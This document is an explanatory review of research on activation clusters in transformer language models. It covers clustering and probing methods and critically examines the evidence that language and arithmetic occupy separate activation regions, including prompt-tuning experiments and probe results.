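# Activation clusters and task families in language models, and what they imply for generalisation between language tasks and arithmetic

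## Activations, clusters and task families

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. As a transformer processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which are the intermediate results of its computation. Anyone with access to the model can record these activations and compare them across inputs. Some inputs produce activations that lie close together and far from those of other inputs, forming groups that researchers call activation clusters. Researchers have used these clusters as clues to which of a model's abilities are related.

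In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) reported that ordinary language tasks share one cluster of activations, while arithmetic has a separate cluster some distance away. They tentatively suggested that this distance may mean the model has not fully integrated the two domains, in which case a single cluster for both could matter for how broadly a model generalises.

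### From tokens to activations

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each token. Every vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information into a token's vector from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each vector by itself. Both add their result to the vector and leave what was there in place, so for any one token:

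activation after layer *l* = activation after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another through it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

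An activation is this running sum for one token at one layer. LLaMA 3.2 1B, the main model in Sedov and colleagues' experiments, has 16 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces 160 activations. Each is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector.

To compare whole sentences or problems, a researcher has to reduce all those activations to one point per input by choosing a layer and then either keeping the last token's activation or averaging over the tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that in models that generate text from left to right, attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones. The argument for using the last token is therefore that only its activation can depend on the entire input. However, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*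 (2026) points out that developers train these models to predict the next token, not to summarise the sentence at its final position. It also notes that middle layers often give better sentence representations than the final layer.

How much it matters which method is used to reduce a passage to one point depends on the purpose. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 methods, using three models and 17 concepts such as academic tone and hedging. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best method averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764, but the gap widened to between 0.04 and 0.11 for concepts of medium difficulty. The difference was much larger in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), where the task was to find the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. On one benchmark, averaging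 over tokens gave 39% accuracy and using the last token gave 29%, which the paper attributes to the last token mostly reflecting what comes next.

For arithmetic, two researchers could find different clusters in the same model with the same inputs if one averages the activations over all tokens and the other uses only the last token's activation. The average over "3*1-2=?" mostly reflects the digits and operators, while the last activation probably reflects more about the number that comes next. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025) uses the last token and ends most of its inputs with a question mark, so that the final token's identity alone could not separate language from arithmetic.

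### How researchers look for clusters

A cluster is a group of activations that lie closer to one another than to the rest, so identifying one requires a measure of closeness. The obvious measure is straight-line distance. The common alternative is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

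Cosine similarity between activations needs a baseline. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, but *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports average similarities between transformer activations well above that level. A similarity of 0.8 between a sum and a news article is therefore uninformative without the figure for two unrelated news articles. A few dimensions with unusually large values can also dominate the result, an effect that *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) investigates.

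Most researchers begin by plotting the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. A plot usually shows the first two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use in this field to Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Because projecting points onto these directions never increases the distance between them, two groups with a clear gap between them in the plot also have a gap in the full space. But groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart along a third direction, so a PCA plot is better evidence that two sets of activations are separate than that they are together. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality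 Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts widely use PCA to identify clusters, even though other methods are better suited to it.

The other popular picture, t-SNE, works differently. For each point *i* it turns the distances *d* to all the other points into a set of weights that add up to one:

weight of *j* for *i* = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all other points

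Near neighbours get large weights and distant points get almost none. The width σᵢ depends on how crowded the point's surroundings are and on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours a point has. The algorithm then arranges the points on a page so that weights computed in a similar way from distances on the page match the original weights as closely as possible.

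t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but loses most other information about distance. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted three groups of points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At low perplexity, the groups looked equally spaced. The method also evens out the sizes of groups. With perplexity set to 2, a plot of random noise showed convincing clumps.

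Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that t-SNE plots can mislead even when the settings are well chosen. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula above by the same factor, which cancels, so the weights do not change. For example, if every point lies at distance 1 from its own group and 3 from the other group, adding 99 to the squared distances makes them 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. The other group was three times as far away and is now only 4% farther, yet t-SNE produces the same plots for both datasets. A t-SNE plot therefore cannot show how strong a cluster is or how far apart two clusters are. The plots still have some value, because earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues review, establish that sufficiently separated groups in the data do appear as separate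 groups in the plot.

Other methods work on the full vectors instead of a picture. In k-means, the analyst chooses a number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It returns *k* groups from any data, including a single even cloud. Hierarchical clustering starts with every point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. Any data will produce a tree too, so the useful information is the distance between the groups joined at each merge.

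The silhouette score grades a grouping once someone has proposed it. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

averaged over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean almost no separation. The two datasets in the example above score 0.67 and 0.04. If the analyst brings the labels (say, "language" and "arithmetic"), a high score shows that those labels fit the geometry. It does not show that they are the best description of it, because some other property that differs between the two sets might fit as well or better.

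A linear probe is a classifier that uses a flat boundary in the space of activations to tell two kinds of input apart. If such a boundary can separate the two kinds perfectly, they are linearly separable. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling of the examples, even a random one, so only the probe's accuracy on examples outside its training set is informative.

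A probe can reach 100% accuracy on two groups of vectors that barely count as clusters by their silhouette score. Suppose each vector has 2,048 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the two groups are 10 apart. Two points from the same group are typically about 64.0 apart, and two points from different groups about 64.8, which gives a silhouette score of roughly 0.01. But a flat boundary halfway between the centres is five standard deviations from each of them, so it misclassifies almost nothing.

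### Regions without inputs

An activation region is a part of activation space, whether or not any ordinary input produces activations there. This matters because researchers can place activations anywhere in the space. Sedov and colleagues trained extra vectors that were far from the activations of normal text, and the model used them just as well.

Some regions of activation space have boundaries that can be detected from the model's output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues took the last token's activation from each of two prompts, moved from one to the other in 50 steps, and measured how much the output changed. For dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, it changed at a fairly steady rate. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper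 with training, and models with random weights had none. The main experiments covered models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma, a Google model family, as an exception to the pattern.

### Task, task family and format

A task is what an input requires the model to do, and its format is the surface form in which the requirement arrives. One sum can come in three formats:

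| Format | Input |
|---|---|
| Digits | 3*1-2=? |
| Number words | three times one minus two equals? |
| Word problem | Three friends each bring one cake, and the guests eat two. How many cakes are left? |

The first two rows are examples from Kisako and colleagues, who wrote the same sums in both formats. All three rows require the same calculation, although the word problem also requires extracting the sum from the story. The task can also change while the format stays roughly constant. "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" is a question in ordinary prose, like the one about the cakes, and has the same answer, 1, but it requires recall rather than calculation.

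Web text and rows of digits differ in both task and format. If the activations form two clusters, this could be because one set of inputs requires arithmetic, or merely because it consists of digits and symbols.

A task family is a set of tasks that people think need the same ability, such as addition and multiplication, or question answering and text completion. The grouping is a hypothesis about the model, which may use different computations for tasks in the same family or the same ones for tasks in different families.

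Four datasets supply most of the inputs in this debate:

- C4 is a large collection of cleaned-up web pages, which stands in for ordinary text.
- SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs short passages with questions about them.
- The DeepMind Mathematics dataset consists of school-style problems that a program generated, arithmetic among them. Sedov and colleagues call it MATH, which is also the name of an unrelated benchmark of competition problems.
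- GSM8K is a set of word problems that people wrote at about elementary-school level.

### Three questions in one word

Someone who says that language and arithmetic form separate clusters may have any of three questions in mind.

Plots, silhouette scores and probes can determine whether the model represents language and arithmetic inputs separately, provided there are proper controls for format.

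Even if the activations for two tasks form separate clusters, the model may still use the same attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of a layer) and feed-forward neurons to produce the answers. Researchers call a small set of these components that suffices for a task a circuit. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single attention head works on a small slice of the activation vector, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The head will therefore process two activations alike if they agree within that slice, even if they are far apart overall. Neighbouring activations can also lead to quite different outputs if they lie on opposite sides of one of the boundaries Janiak and colleagues describe.

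Probes do not help much here either. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe reveals a correlation but provides no evidence that the model uses the information. In Agarwal's benchmark, for most concepts, a direction that detected the concept well did far less to bring it into the model's writing when added to the activations. Finding out whether a model uses the information requires intervening on it. Kisako and colleagues suggest that if language and arithmetic are dissociated, it should be possible to damage a model's fluency without harming its reasoning, or the other way round.

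Transfer is the question of whether learning one task helps with another. It concerns how a model's weights change in training, whereas a cluster describes activations in a model whose weights are fixed. Two tasks with distant clusters may still depend on many of the same weights, so practice on one could improve or damage performance on the other. Kisako and colleagues treat learnability as a separate matter that needs its own experiments, such as training models with part of the language data left out. Sedov and colleagues asked about generalisation, which is mainly a question of transfer, but the plots that prompted their question show only where activations lie.

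## The prompt-tuning study that raised the question

Sedov and colleagues found the two clusters while studying prompt tuning, a way to adapt a language model to a task by training only a few extra vectors. Their December 2024 paper is mainly about where those vectors end up and whether their position matters.

### Prompt tuning and embedding collapse

The usual way to steer a model without retraining it is to write instructions in front of the input. The model looks up a vector, called a token embedding, for each token of the instructions. Prompt tuning leaves out the words and trains the vectors themselves. The developer freezes the model's weights, places a few vectors before those of the input, and adjusts them until the model gives the correct outputs a high probability. With *P* for the trained vectors, *X* for an input and *Y* for its correct output, training looks for the *P* that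 minimises

−log Pr(*Y* | *P*, *X*)

summed over the training examples. The vectors can take any values, so they do not have to match any word.

The method comes from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021). On a set of English comprehension tasks, it worked as well as retraining all 11 billion weights of the paper's largest model. A five-vector prompt for that model contains 20,480 numbers.

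Sedov and colleagues trained 20 vectors for LLaMA 3.2 1B. In a variant called deep prompt tuning, they also trained 20 vectors at each of the last three layers. Input tokens could attend to these vectors within each layer, but the model discarded that layer's outputs at the vectors' own positions.

Embedding collapse is the tendency of trained vectors to converge on the embeddings of existing tokens. Sedov and colleagues initially worried that it would make a prompt fit its training task too closely and generalise poorly. They credit the observation to Lester and colleagues, who did not use the term. Lester and colleagues looked up the five tokens nearest to each trained vector by cosine similarity and found groups of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". The neighbours of random vectors were not related in this way. This is limited evidence of collapse, because every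 vector has a nearest token, however far away it is.

Other researchers have found that trained prompts can lie far from any word. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, reported that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, started each vector at the embedding of a real token. After training, 84% to 100% of the vectors in each of six models were still nearest to their starting token, but in five of the models the median cosine similarity to that token had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.34. Someone who looked only at the nearest tokens would have thought these vectors had hardly moved.

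### Choosing where the vectors start

Sedov and colleagues varied the vectors' starting positions to control where they ended up after training. They borrowed terms from Bayesian statistics, calling the starting distributions priors and the trained positions posteriors. But a prior only set the starting values, and training could then move the vectors anywhere.

| Prior | Source of the starting vectors |
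|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Random values around zero, with the same small spread in every dimension |
| Fitted Gaussian | Random draws with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings or activations |
| Exclusion Gaussian | Draws from a slightly wider distribution, minus most of those where the fitted Gaussian is dense |
| Interpolated Gaussian | Random mixtures of a draw from a Gaussian fitted to C4 and a draw from one fitted to arithmetic |
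| VAE | Samples from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data like its training data (here, SQuAD activations) |

They also used Xavier initialisation, a common default that produced a narrow cloud of vectors.

Two of these priors were weak tests. The VAE's samples collapsed into one tight clump, despite several attempts to spread them out. The exclusion prior was meant to keep the starting vectors out of the dense part of the embedding space, but its formula multiplies the variance by only 5^(2/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. LLaMA 3.2 1B has 2,048 dimensions, so the variance grows by about 0.16%. Relative to the spread in each direction, the draws that survive the exclusion step lie only about 2% farther from the centre than ordinary draws from the fitted Gaussian, so it is unsurprising that this prior performed the same as the others.

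### What the plots show

Sedov and colleagues first traced individual sentences from token to token through the token embeddings, then through higher-layer activations. The paths jumped around, and on the embedding plot they were only slightly more concentrated than random walks through the vocabulary. A sentence's tokens are therefore scattered across its task's cluster rather than confined to one part of it. At each layer the researchers plotted, the activations formed roughly a single cloud.

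They then compared datasets. In a PCA plot of LLaMA's last layer, the SQuAD activations lay close to those of C4. The activations of the four meaningful tokens in one sampled answer were near each other but also mixed in with those of the question. One of the plot's most visible features, a long tail on one side, had nothing to do with the task. It consisted of padding, the filler tokens that bring inputs to the same length.

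Arithmetic problems from the DeepMind dataset formed a separate cluster at the last layer. Sedov and colleagues say the separation holds at all layers, although for LLaMA they show it only at the last. They also found that adding arithmetic to the plot made the difference between C4 and SQuAD easier to see, which is a reason for caution about the claim that language tasks share one cluster. If the plot uses PCA, as their other plots of LLaMA's activations do, its axes depend on which datasets are included, so C4 and SQuAD may have seemed to overlap in the earlier plot only because of its axes.

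The most striking plot is of a different model, Google's older T5-base. It shows average activations for C4 and for six kinds of arithmetic problem. The six kinds lie far from C4 and from each other, though the sizes of the gaps mean little in a t-SNE plot. Sedov and colleagues took the gaps between the arithmetic tasks as probable evidence that T5 generalises poorly across them, and expected newer models to do better. They did not report T5's accuracy on any of the six tasks, or how training on one affected performance on another.

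The abstract describes the language cluster as containing question answering and "MLM", or masked language modelling, in which a model fills in words hidden from a text. But LLaMA predicts the next token, and no experiment in the paper uses a masked-word task. The activations close to SQuAD's are those of ordinary web text from C4. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the finding that different language tasks share a cluster comes from comparing web pages with encyclopedia passages and questions about them, all of which are English prose. Including a language task with an unusual format, or arithmetic written out in words, would have been more informative.

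None of these plots comes with a measure of distance, such as a silhouette score or the accuracy of a linear probe. Kisako and colleagues later supplied some of these measurements.

### Prompts in regions that ordinary text does not reach

The results for the trained vectors bear most directly on the debate. When Sedov and colleagues started from the fitted Gaussian at the token level, a few vectors ended up near the embeddings of ordinary text, while others stayed well outside them and roughly kept the shape of the prior. At the last layer, the trained vectors did not overlap with ordinary activations. Vectors that started between the C4 and arithmetic clusters also worked.

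Sedov and colleagues report the same final quality on validation data (examples kept out of training) in every case, though vectors that started in distant regions took longer to reach it. They conclude that the model can make full use of prompt vectors wherever they lie, but call the interpolation result weak evidence.

Even that may be generous, because the paper has no table of task scores, so a reader cannot tell how close "the same" is. It also gives no results for the model without a trained prompt. If tuning helped only a little from any starting point, we would expect equal results, and the abstract describes the final capabilities of prompt tuning as limited. There appears to be no published replication.

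It is also unclear whether the distant vectors helped performance. Sedov and colleagues argue that the few vectors near ordinary text could not have been enough, because Lester and colleagues found that very short prompts perform poorly. But when Zhang and colleagues trained prompts to reproduce the gains from a round of mathematical training in a 20-billion-parameter model, two vectors recovered 51% of the improvement, eight recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%. Smaller models probably need more vectors. In the deep variant, the 20 vectors at the input were trained at the same time and may have been responsible for most of the performance. Deleting the distant vectors and testing the model again would have shown whether they helped.

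Lester and colleagues give another reason for caution. In their smaller models, starting values made a large difference to performance, and the difference disappeared only at 11 billion parameters. LLaMA 3.2 1B is much smaller, although the two studies used different models, tasks and starting values.

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) gives firmer evidence for the general idea that position is a poor guide to function. The researchers trained prompts for five classification tasks while penalising their distance from an irrelevant text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks. On four of the tasks, at least 94% of the prompts' nearest tokens matched the chosen text, and accuracy fell by 2% or less. On film-review sentiment, for example, it fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. Results were slightly worse on the fifth task by both measures. The model was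 GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, found that how a prompt changes in training can matter more than where it starts. They trained prompts from three random starting points and subtracted each starting point from the trained prompt. Adding the difference to another starting point usually worked as well as the original trained prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original prompts scored 66.3 on a version of SQuAD, and the prompts rebuilt this way scored 66.4. The one large failure was on classifying questions by the type of answer they need, where T5-base fell from 95.5 to 26.5.

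The way LLaMA processes vectors may partly explain why so many of them kept the shape of their prior. Each layer rescales vectors to a standard size before applying attention. In the deep variant, a trained vector can affect the input only through attention, so making it ten times longer would move it far away on a plot but leave the model's output unchanged. Attention in LLaMA 3.2 1B also reduces the 2,048 numbers in each vector to at most 1,024 independent ones, and little in training would change the part that is discarded.

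The arrangement of a prompt's vectors relative to each other might still matter. In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts on GSM8K word problems and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and a measure of the gaps between neighbouring vectors. The correlation could simply be because both increase during training.

### Prompt vectors and task activations

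Even if prompts work equally well everywhere, that does not mean task activations could lie anywhere. The researcher supplies the prompt vectors, which other tokens attend to, while the model computes task activations from the input. The activations of a question and its answer could therefore stay in their usual cluster even when the prompt vectors are far outside it. Sedov and colleagues plotted the trained vectors but did not show what happened to the question and answer activations once those vectors were in place.

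Zhang and colleagues tested how one of their mathematical prompts worked by blocking different tokens from attending to it. The prompt kept 80% of its benefit when only the response tokens could attend to it, and 33% when only the input tokens could. It therefore worked mainly through direct attention from the response, and much less by changing how the model processed the question. Similarly, *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) reports that trained prompts changed sentence representations little in the intermediate layers and mostly in later ones.

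A prompt can also work in a region that the model has learned nothing about. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that trained vectors matching no token could steer even untrained networks. So if a prompt works in the gap between language and arithmetic, that is poor evidence that the gap contains a useful mixture of the two.

### Two readings and a proposed experiment

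Sedov and colleagues suggested two ways to interpret the clusters, and they put both forward as questions.

On the first reading, the distance between the language and arithmetic clusters means that the model has not fully integrated the two domains, which would worry anyone who hopes that skill in one will carry over to the other. However, the study did not measure transfer, and the difference in format between prose and digits could produce separate clusters even in a model that had fully integrated the two domains.

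The second reading is that a single cluster may not matter for generalisation. The prompt experiments offer some support, since they suggest that a model can use vectors from outside its normal clusters. But validation only tests a prompt on more examples of the same task, and prompts that do equally well there may generalise differently. In *Concentrate Attention* (2024), ordinary prompt tuning was tested on film-review sentiment, which was outside the training domain, and its scores ranged from 62.0 to 67.3 across five methods of setting the starting values.

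Sedov and colleagues proposed an experiment to find out whether a single cluster matters. A researcher would fine-tune a model on a new task twice, using an extra term in the training objective to encourage the new activations to join the existing cluster in one run and to form a separate cluster in the other. They would then compare how well the two resulting models integrated the new task with what they had already learned. Sedov and colleagues expected integration to be hard to measure. One option would be to teach both models a new kind of calculation in digits, check that they are equally good at it, and then test them on word problems that require it.

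This design is better than comparing plots because it changes the clusters directly. It could still fail if a model satisfied the extra term in a trivial way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 models to 17 tasks by adding one fixed vector to every activation at each layer. Average accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746, about the same as with LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weights. Adding a fixed vector moves a whole cluster without changing the distances within it, and only the original model distinguishes one input from another. A model in the proposed experiment could therefore form a separate cluster by adding the same offset to every activation for the new task, and later layers could subtract it. The two models' plots would then look very different even though both models processed the task in the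 same way.

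## How far apart language and arithmetic lie in trained models

Kisako and colleagues measured the gap between language and arithmetic two months after Sedov and colleagues plotted one. Brain-imaging studies suggest that people use different brain areas for language and reasoning, so Kisako and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have a similar division. They chose simple arithmetic as the reasoning task.

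They tested three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-9b-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each input, they recorded the last token's activation at every layer.

### Six sets of inputs

| Set | Number of inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 500 (100 each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic) | How do you view the nature of the world we live in? |
| Number questions | 200 (English and Chinese) | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? |
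| Equations | 100 | 3*1-2=? |
| Spelled-out equations | 200 (English and Chinese) | three times one minus two equals? |
| Mixed questions | 200 | {the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=? |
| Word problems | Drawn from GSM8K | A problem about how much fibre a robe needs, given 2 bolts of blue and half as much white |

Kisako and colleagues classified general text and number questions as language, and both kinds of equation as arithmetic. They kept the mixed questions and word problems, which require both abilities, for a later test.

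The general text in five languages makes the language group very broad, which should make it harder to separate from arithmetic. The number questions have numerical answers but require no calculation, so a boundary between them and the equations cannot simply be due to whether the model is about to produce a number. The spelled-out equations contain no digits or symbols, which removes the most obvious difference in format.

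Kisako and colleagues put the same instruction, to answer with numbers alone, in front of every input except the general text. Any comparison between general text and another set therefore also compares inputs without that instruction to inputs with it. The best-controlled comparison in the study is between number questions and spelled-out equations, because both sets have the instruction, consist of words, come in English and Chinese, and require a number as the answer.

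### A boundary and a distance

The first measure was a linear support vector machine, a type of linear probe. It learns a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation *h*, and an offset *b*. It then assigns an input to one class if

*w* · *h* + *b* > 0

and to the other class if not. Many flat boundaries may separate the training examples, and the support vector machine looks for the one with the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. Kisako and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation: they divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set once.

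To measure distance, Kisako and colleagues used the generalised discrimination value (GDV), which Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How deep is deep enough?*. The calculation starts by rescaling each dimension: the analyst subtracts its mean and divides by twice its standard deviation. This stops a few dimensions with unusually large values from dominating the result. For two groups A and B in *D* dimensions, the score is then

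GDV = [(average distance within A + average distance within B) ÷ 2 − average distance between A and B] ÷ √*D*

It is zero when the groups overlap completely and becomes more negative as they separate. For two groups of equal size, the lowest possible value is −1, which requires all the points in each group to coincide.

Kisako and colleagues give a shorter formula, which adds the two within-group distances instead of averaging them. Taken literally, it would score completely overlapping groups at about +0.7, but Kisako and colleagues also write that such groups score zero, so the formula is probably shorthand for the original.

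The GDV is easier to interpret as a ratio of distances. Let *p* be the typical distance within a group and *q* the typical distance between groups, both divided by √*D*. In a high-dimensional space with two groups of equal size, the rescaling makes *p*² + *q*² equal 1. The GDV is *p* − *q*, so each score corresponds to one value of *q*/*p*. At −0.1, two points from different groups are about 15% farther apart than two points from the same group. At −0.5, they are about 2.2 times as far apart.

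A probe can easily separate groups whose GDV is close to zero. In the earlier example, a flat boundary divides two groups of 2,048-number vectors almost perfectly, yet their GDV is about −0.01. The same thing happens with real activations. *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models* (Kissane, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) compared phrasal verbs such as "give up" with prepositional verbs such as "look at" in BERT, an older Google model. A linear support vector machine reached 99% accuracy on verbs outside its training data, but the strongest GDV at any layer was −0.049, which corresponds to a difference in distance of about 7%. Accuracy and GDV were not significantly correlated across layers.

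Kissane and colleagues used linear classifiers, so the 99% accuracy means that a linear boundary separates the verb types very well. They took the high accuracy and weak GDV together as a sign that the boundary may not be linear, but a simpler explanation is that the verb types differ consistently in a few directions, while most of the distance between any two activations comes from other properties of the sentences.

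### The results

The probe separated language from arithmetic with 100% accuracy at every layer except the embedding layer, where a token's activation is just the vector looked up for that token. Kisako and colleagues present this result mainly for Gemma.

The GDV was negative for most pairs of sets at most layers, and they also report negative scores for Llama and Qwen. They conclude that language and arithmetic occupy completely separate regions from the first layer on. But a negative GDV only means that activations from different groups are farther apart on average than activations from the same group. Even combined with perfect accuracy, a negative GDV is compatible with anything from two compact, distant clusters to two clouds whose centres are slightly offset.

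Kisako and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how far apart a pair was and how similar its inputs looked. For example, general text was about as far from the spelled-out equations as from the equations in digits. They take this as evidence that distance does not depend on superficial similarity. However, the instruction may have contributed to this result, since it came before both kinds of equation but not before the general text. Whether arithmetic is its own cluster depends mainly on whether the two kinds of equation lie closer to each other than either does to number questions.

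### What 100% accuracy can mean

A flat boundary in *d* dimensions can fit almost any labelling of a small dataset because it has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers, *d* weights and one offset. Suppose we want *w* · *h* + *b* to equal 1 for every language activation and −1 for every arithmetic one. Each activation then gives one linear equation. If there are at most *d* + 1 activations and they are in general position, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. In a plane, general position means that no three points lie on a line. A straight line can divide three such points in any way, but it cannot separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

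Activations in Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, and those in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096. The language and arithmetic sets contain 1,000 inputs, and each round of cross-validation trains on 800 of them. A boundary that fits all 800 would almost certainly exist even if Kisako and colleagues had assigned the labels at random.

Such a boundary would be useless on new examples, though. With real labels, a classifier that always answered "language" would be right 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 inputs are language. An accuracy of 100% on held-out inputs therefore means that the probe learned a consistent difference between the two groups.

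Cross-validation shows that the boundary works for more inputs of the same kinds, but it leaves open what the difference consists of and whether the boundary would work for arithmetic in a new format. The held-out inputs came from the same sets as the training inputs, so an equation in the test set looked much like those in training. The spelled-out equations were also translations of the equations in digits, so one version of a sum could be in the training data while another was in the test data.

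The same kind of classifier also separated general text from number questions, and equations from spelled-out equations, with 100% accuracy. General text and number questions differ in whether they include the instruction, which would be enough by itself to separate them. The two kinds of equation pose the same sums and differ only in how they are written, as in "3\*1-2=?" and "three times one minus two equals?", so perfect separation does not show that two kinds of text belong to different task families.

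The probe found a perfect boundary both within and between families, so its accuracy doesn't show which distances are larger. This makes the result hard to use as evidence for the clusters that Sedov and colleagues described, which require the activations within each family to be close compared with the distance between families.

### Wording and the final question mark

Most of the inputs end in a question mark, so these have the same last-token activation at the embedding layer, and no classifier could tell them apart there. Kisako and colleagues argue that the separation cannot be due only to different tokens, because it is perfect at the first layer but not at the embedding layer.

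That argument rules out only the identity of the last token. After one round of attention, the question mark's activation can differ depending on whether it follows "three times one minus two equals" or "What is the atomic number of hydrogen".

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general version of this point. Under mild assumptions about the model and its training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final activation at the last token. For prompts that differ at an earlier token, part of the proof uses one attention head that attends from the last position to the first token where they differ. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same last-token activation.

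Attention makes the difference easy for a linear probe to detect, although the theorem alone allows it to be tiny or too irregular for such a probe. Each head takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' vectors and applies a fixed linear transformation. If a first-layer head spread its attention evenly, the question mark would receive something close to the average embedding of the whole input. An average over "three", "times", "minus" and "equals" lies in a different direction from an average over ordinary prose, and a linear probe is well suited to finding that direction. Real heads do not spread their attention evenly, but many of them together can carry much information about which words came before.

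The timing also favours an explanation based on wording. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced how Llama-3 8B solves simple word problems. Information about which operation to use reached the last token at around layers 13 and 14, the numbers followed at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18. Bare equations may need less preparation, but a model is unlikely to have worked out a three-term sum after one layer, so whatever separated the sets at that point was probably already in the text.

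Perfect accuracy at later layers adds little to this. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a difference in wording that reaches the question mark at layer 1 can still be there at layer 30. The probe may be using that difference even if the model is calculating by then. If a second difference appears, the probe's score can't rise because it is already perfect.

Kisako and colleagues also shuffled the word order of the English general texts and plotted the results for Gemma. The shuffled texts lay close to the originals and far from arithmetic, and drifted away from the originals only gradually through the layers. This would also be expected if the activations mostly reflected vocabulary, because a text and its shuffled version contain the same words. Language and arithmetic inputs contain different words, and the probe could separate them immediately.

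The spelled-out equations partly address this objection, because the probe separates them perfectly from number questions and so the boundary cannot depend only on digits and symbols. But their vocabulary is just a few number words, the names of three operations and "equals". Searching for the word "equals" would probably separate nearly all the English equations from the number questions without any language model. The equations also follow a rigid pattern that ordinary questions do not.

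Three more tests would help here. Training the same kind of classifier on simple word counts would show how much of the separation the vocabulary can explain. Training the probe on equations in digits and testing it on spelled-out ones would show whether it can handle a change of format. The third test would keep the expression the same and change what the model has to do with it. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) did this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, though they studied circuits rather than clusters, and found that sums in digits and in words use similar circuits.

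### Where word problems fall

To test unfamiliar formats, Kisako and colleagues applied the classifier they had trained on language and equations to the mixed questions and word problems, without retraining it. They reasoned that a model would first have to understand the text and then do the calculation, so its activations might move from the language side of the boundary to the arithmetic side and perhaps back again.

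At every layer, the classifier placed the activations for both the mixed questions and the word problems on the language side. Measured by the GDV, these activations also formed their own clusters, separate from both the language sets and the equations.

Kisako and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic region they found with equations is specific to that task format. They think a model has many arithmetic regions, each for a particular format, and none that every calculation passes through. They describe this division as finer than the split between language and arithmetic, and note that it seems implausible as a model of human cognition.

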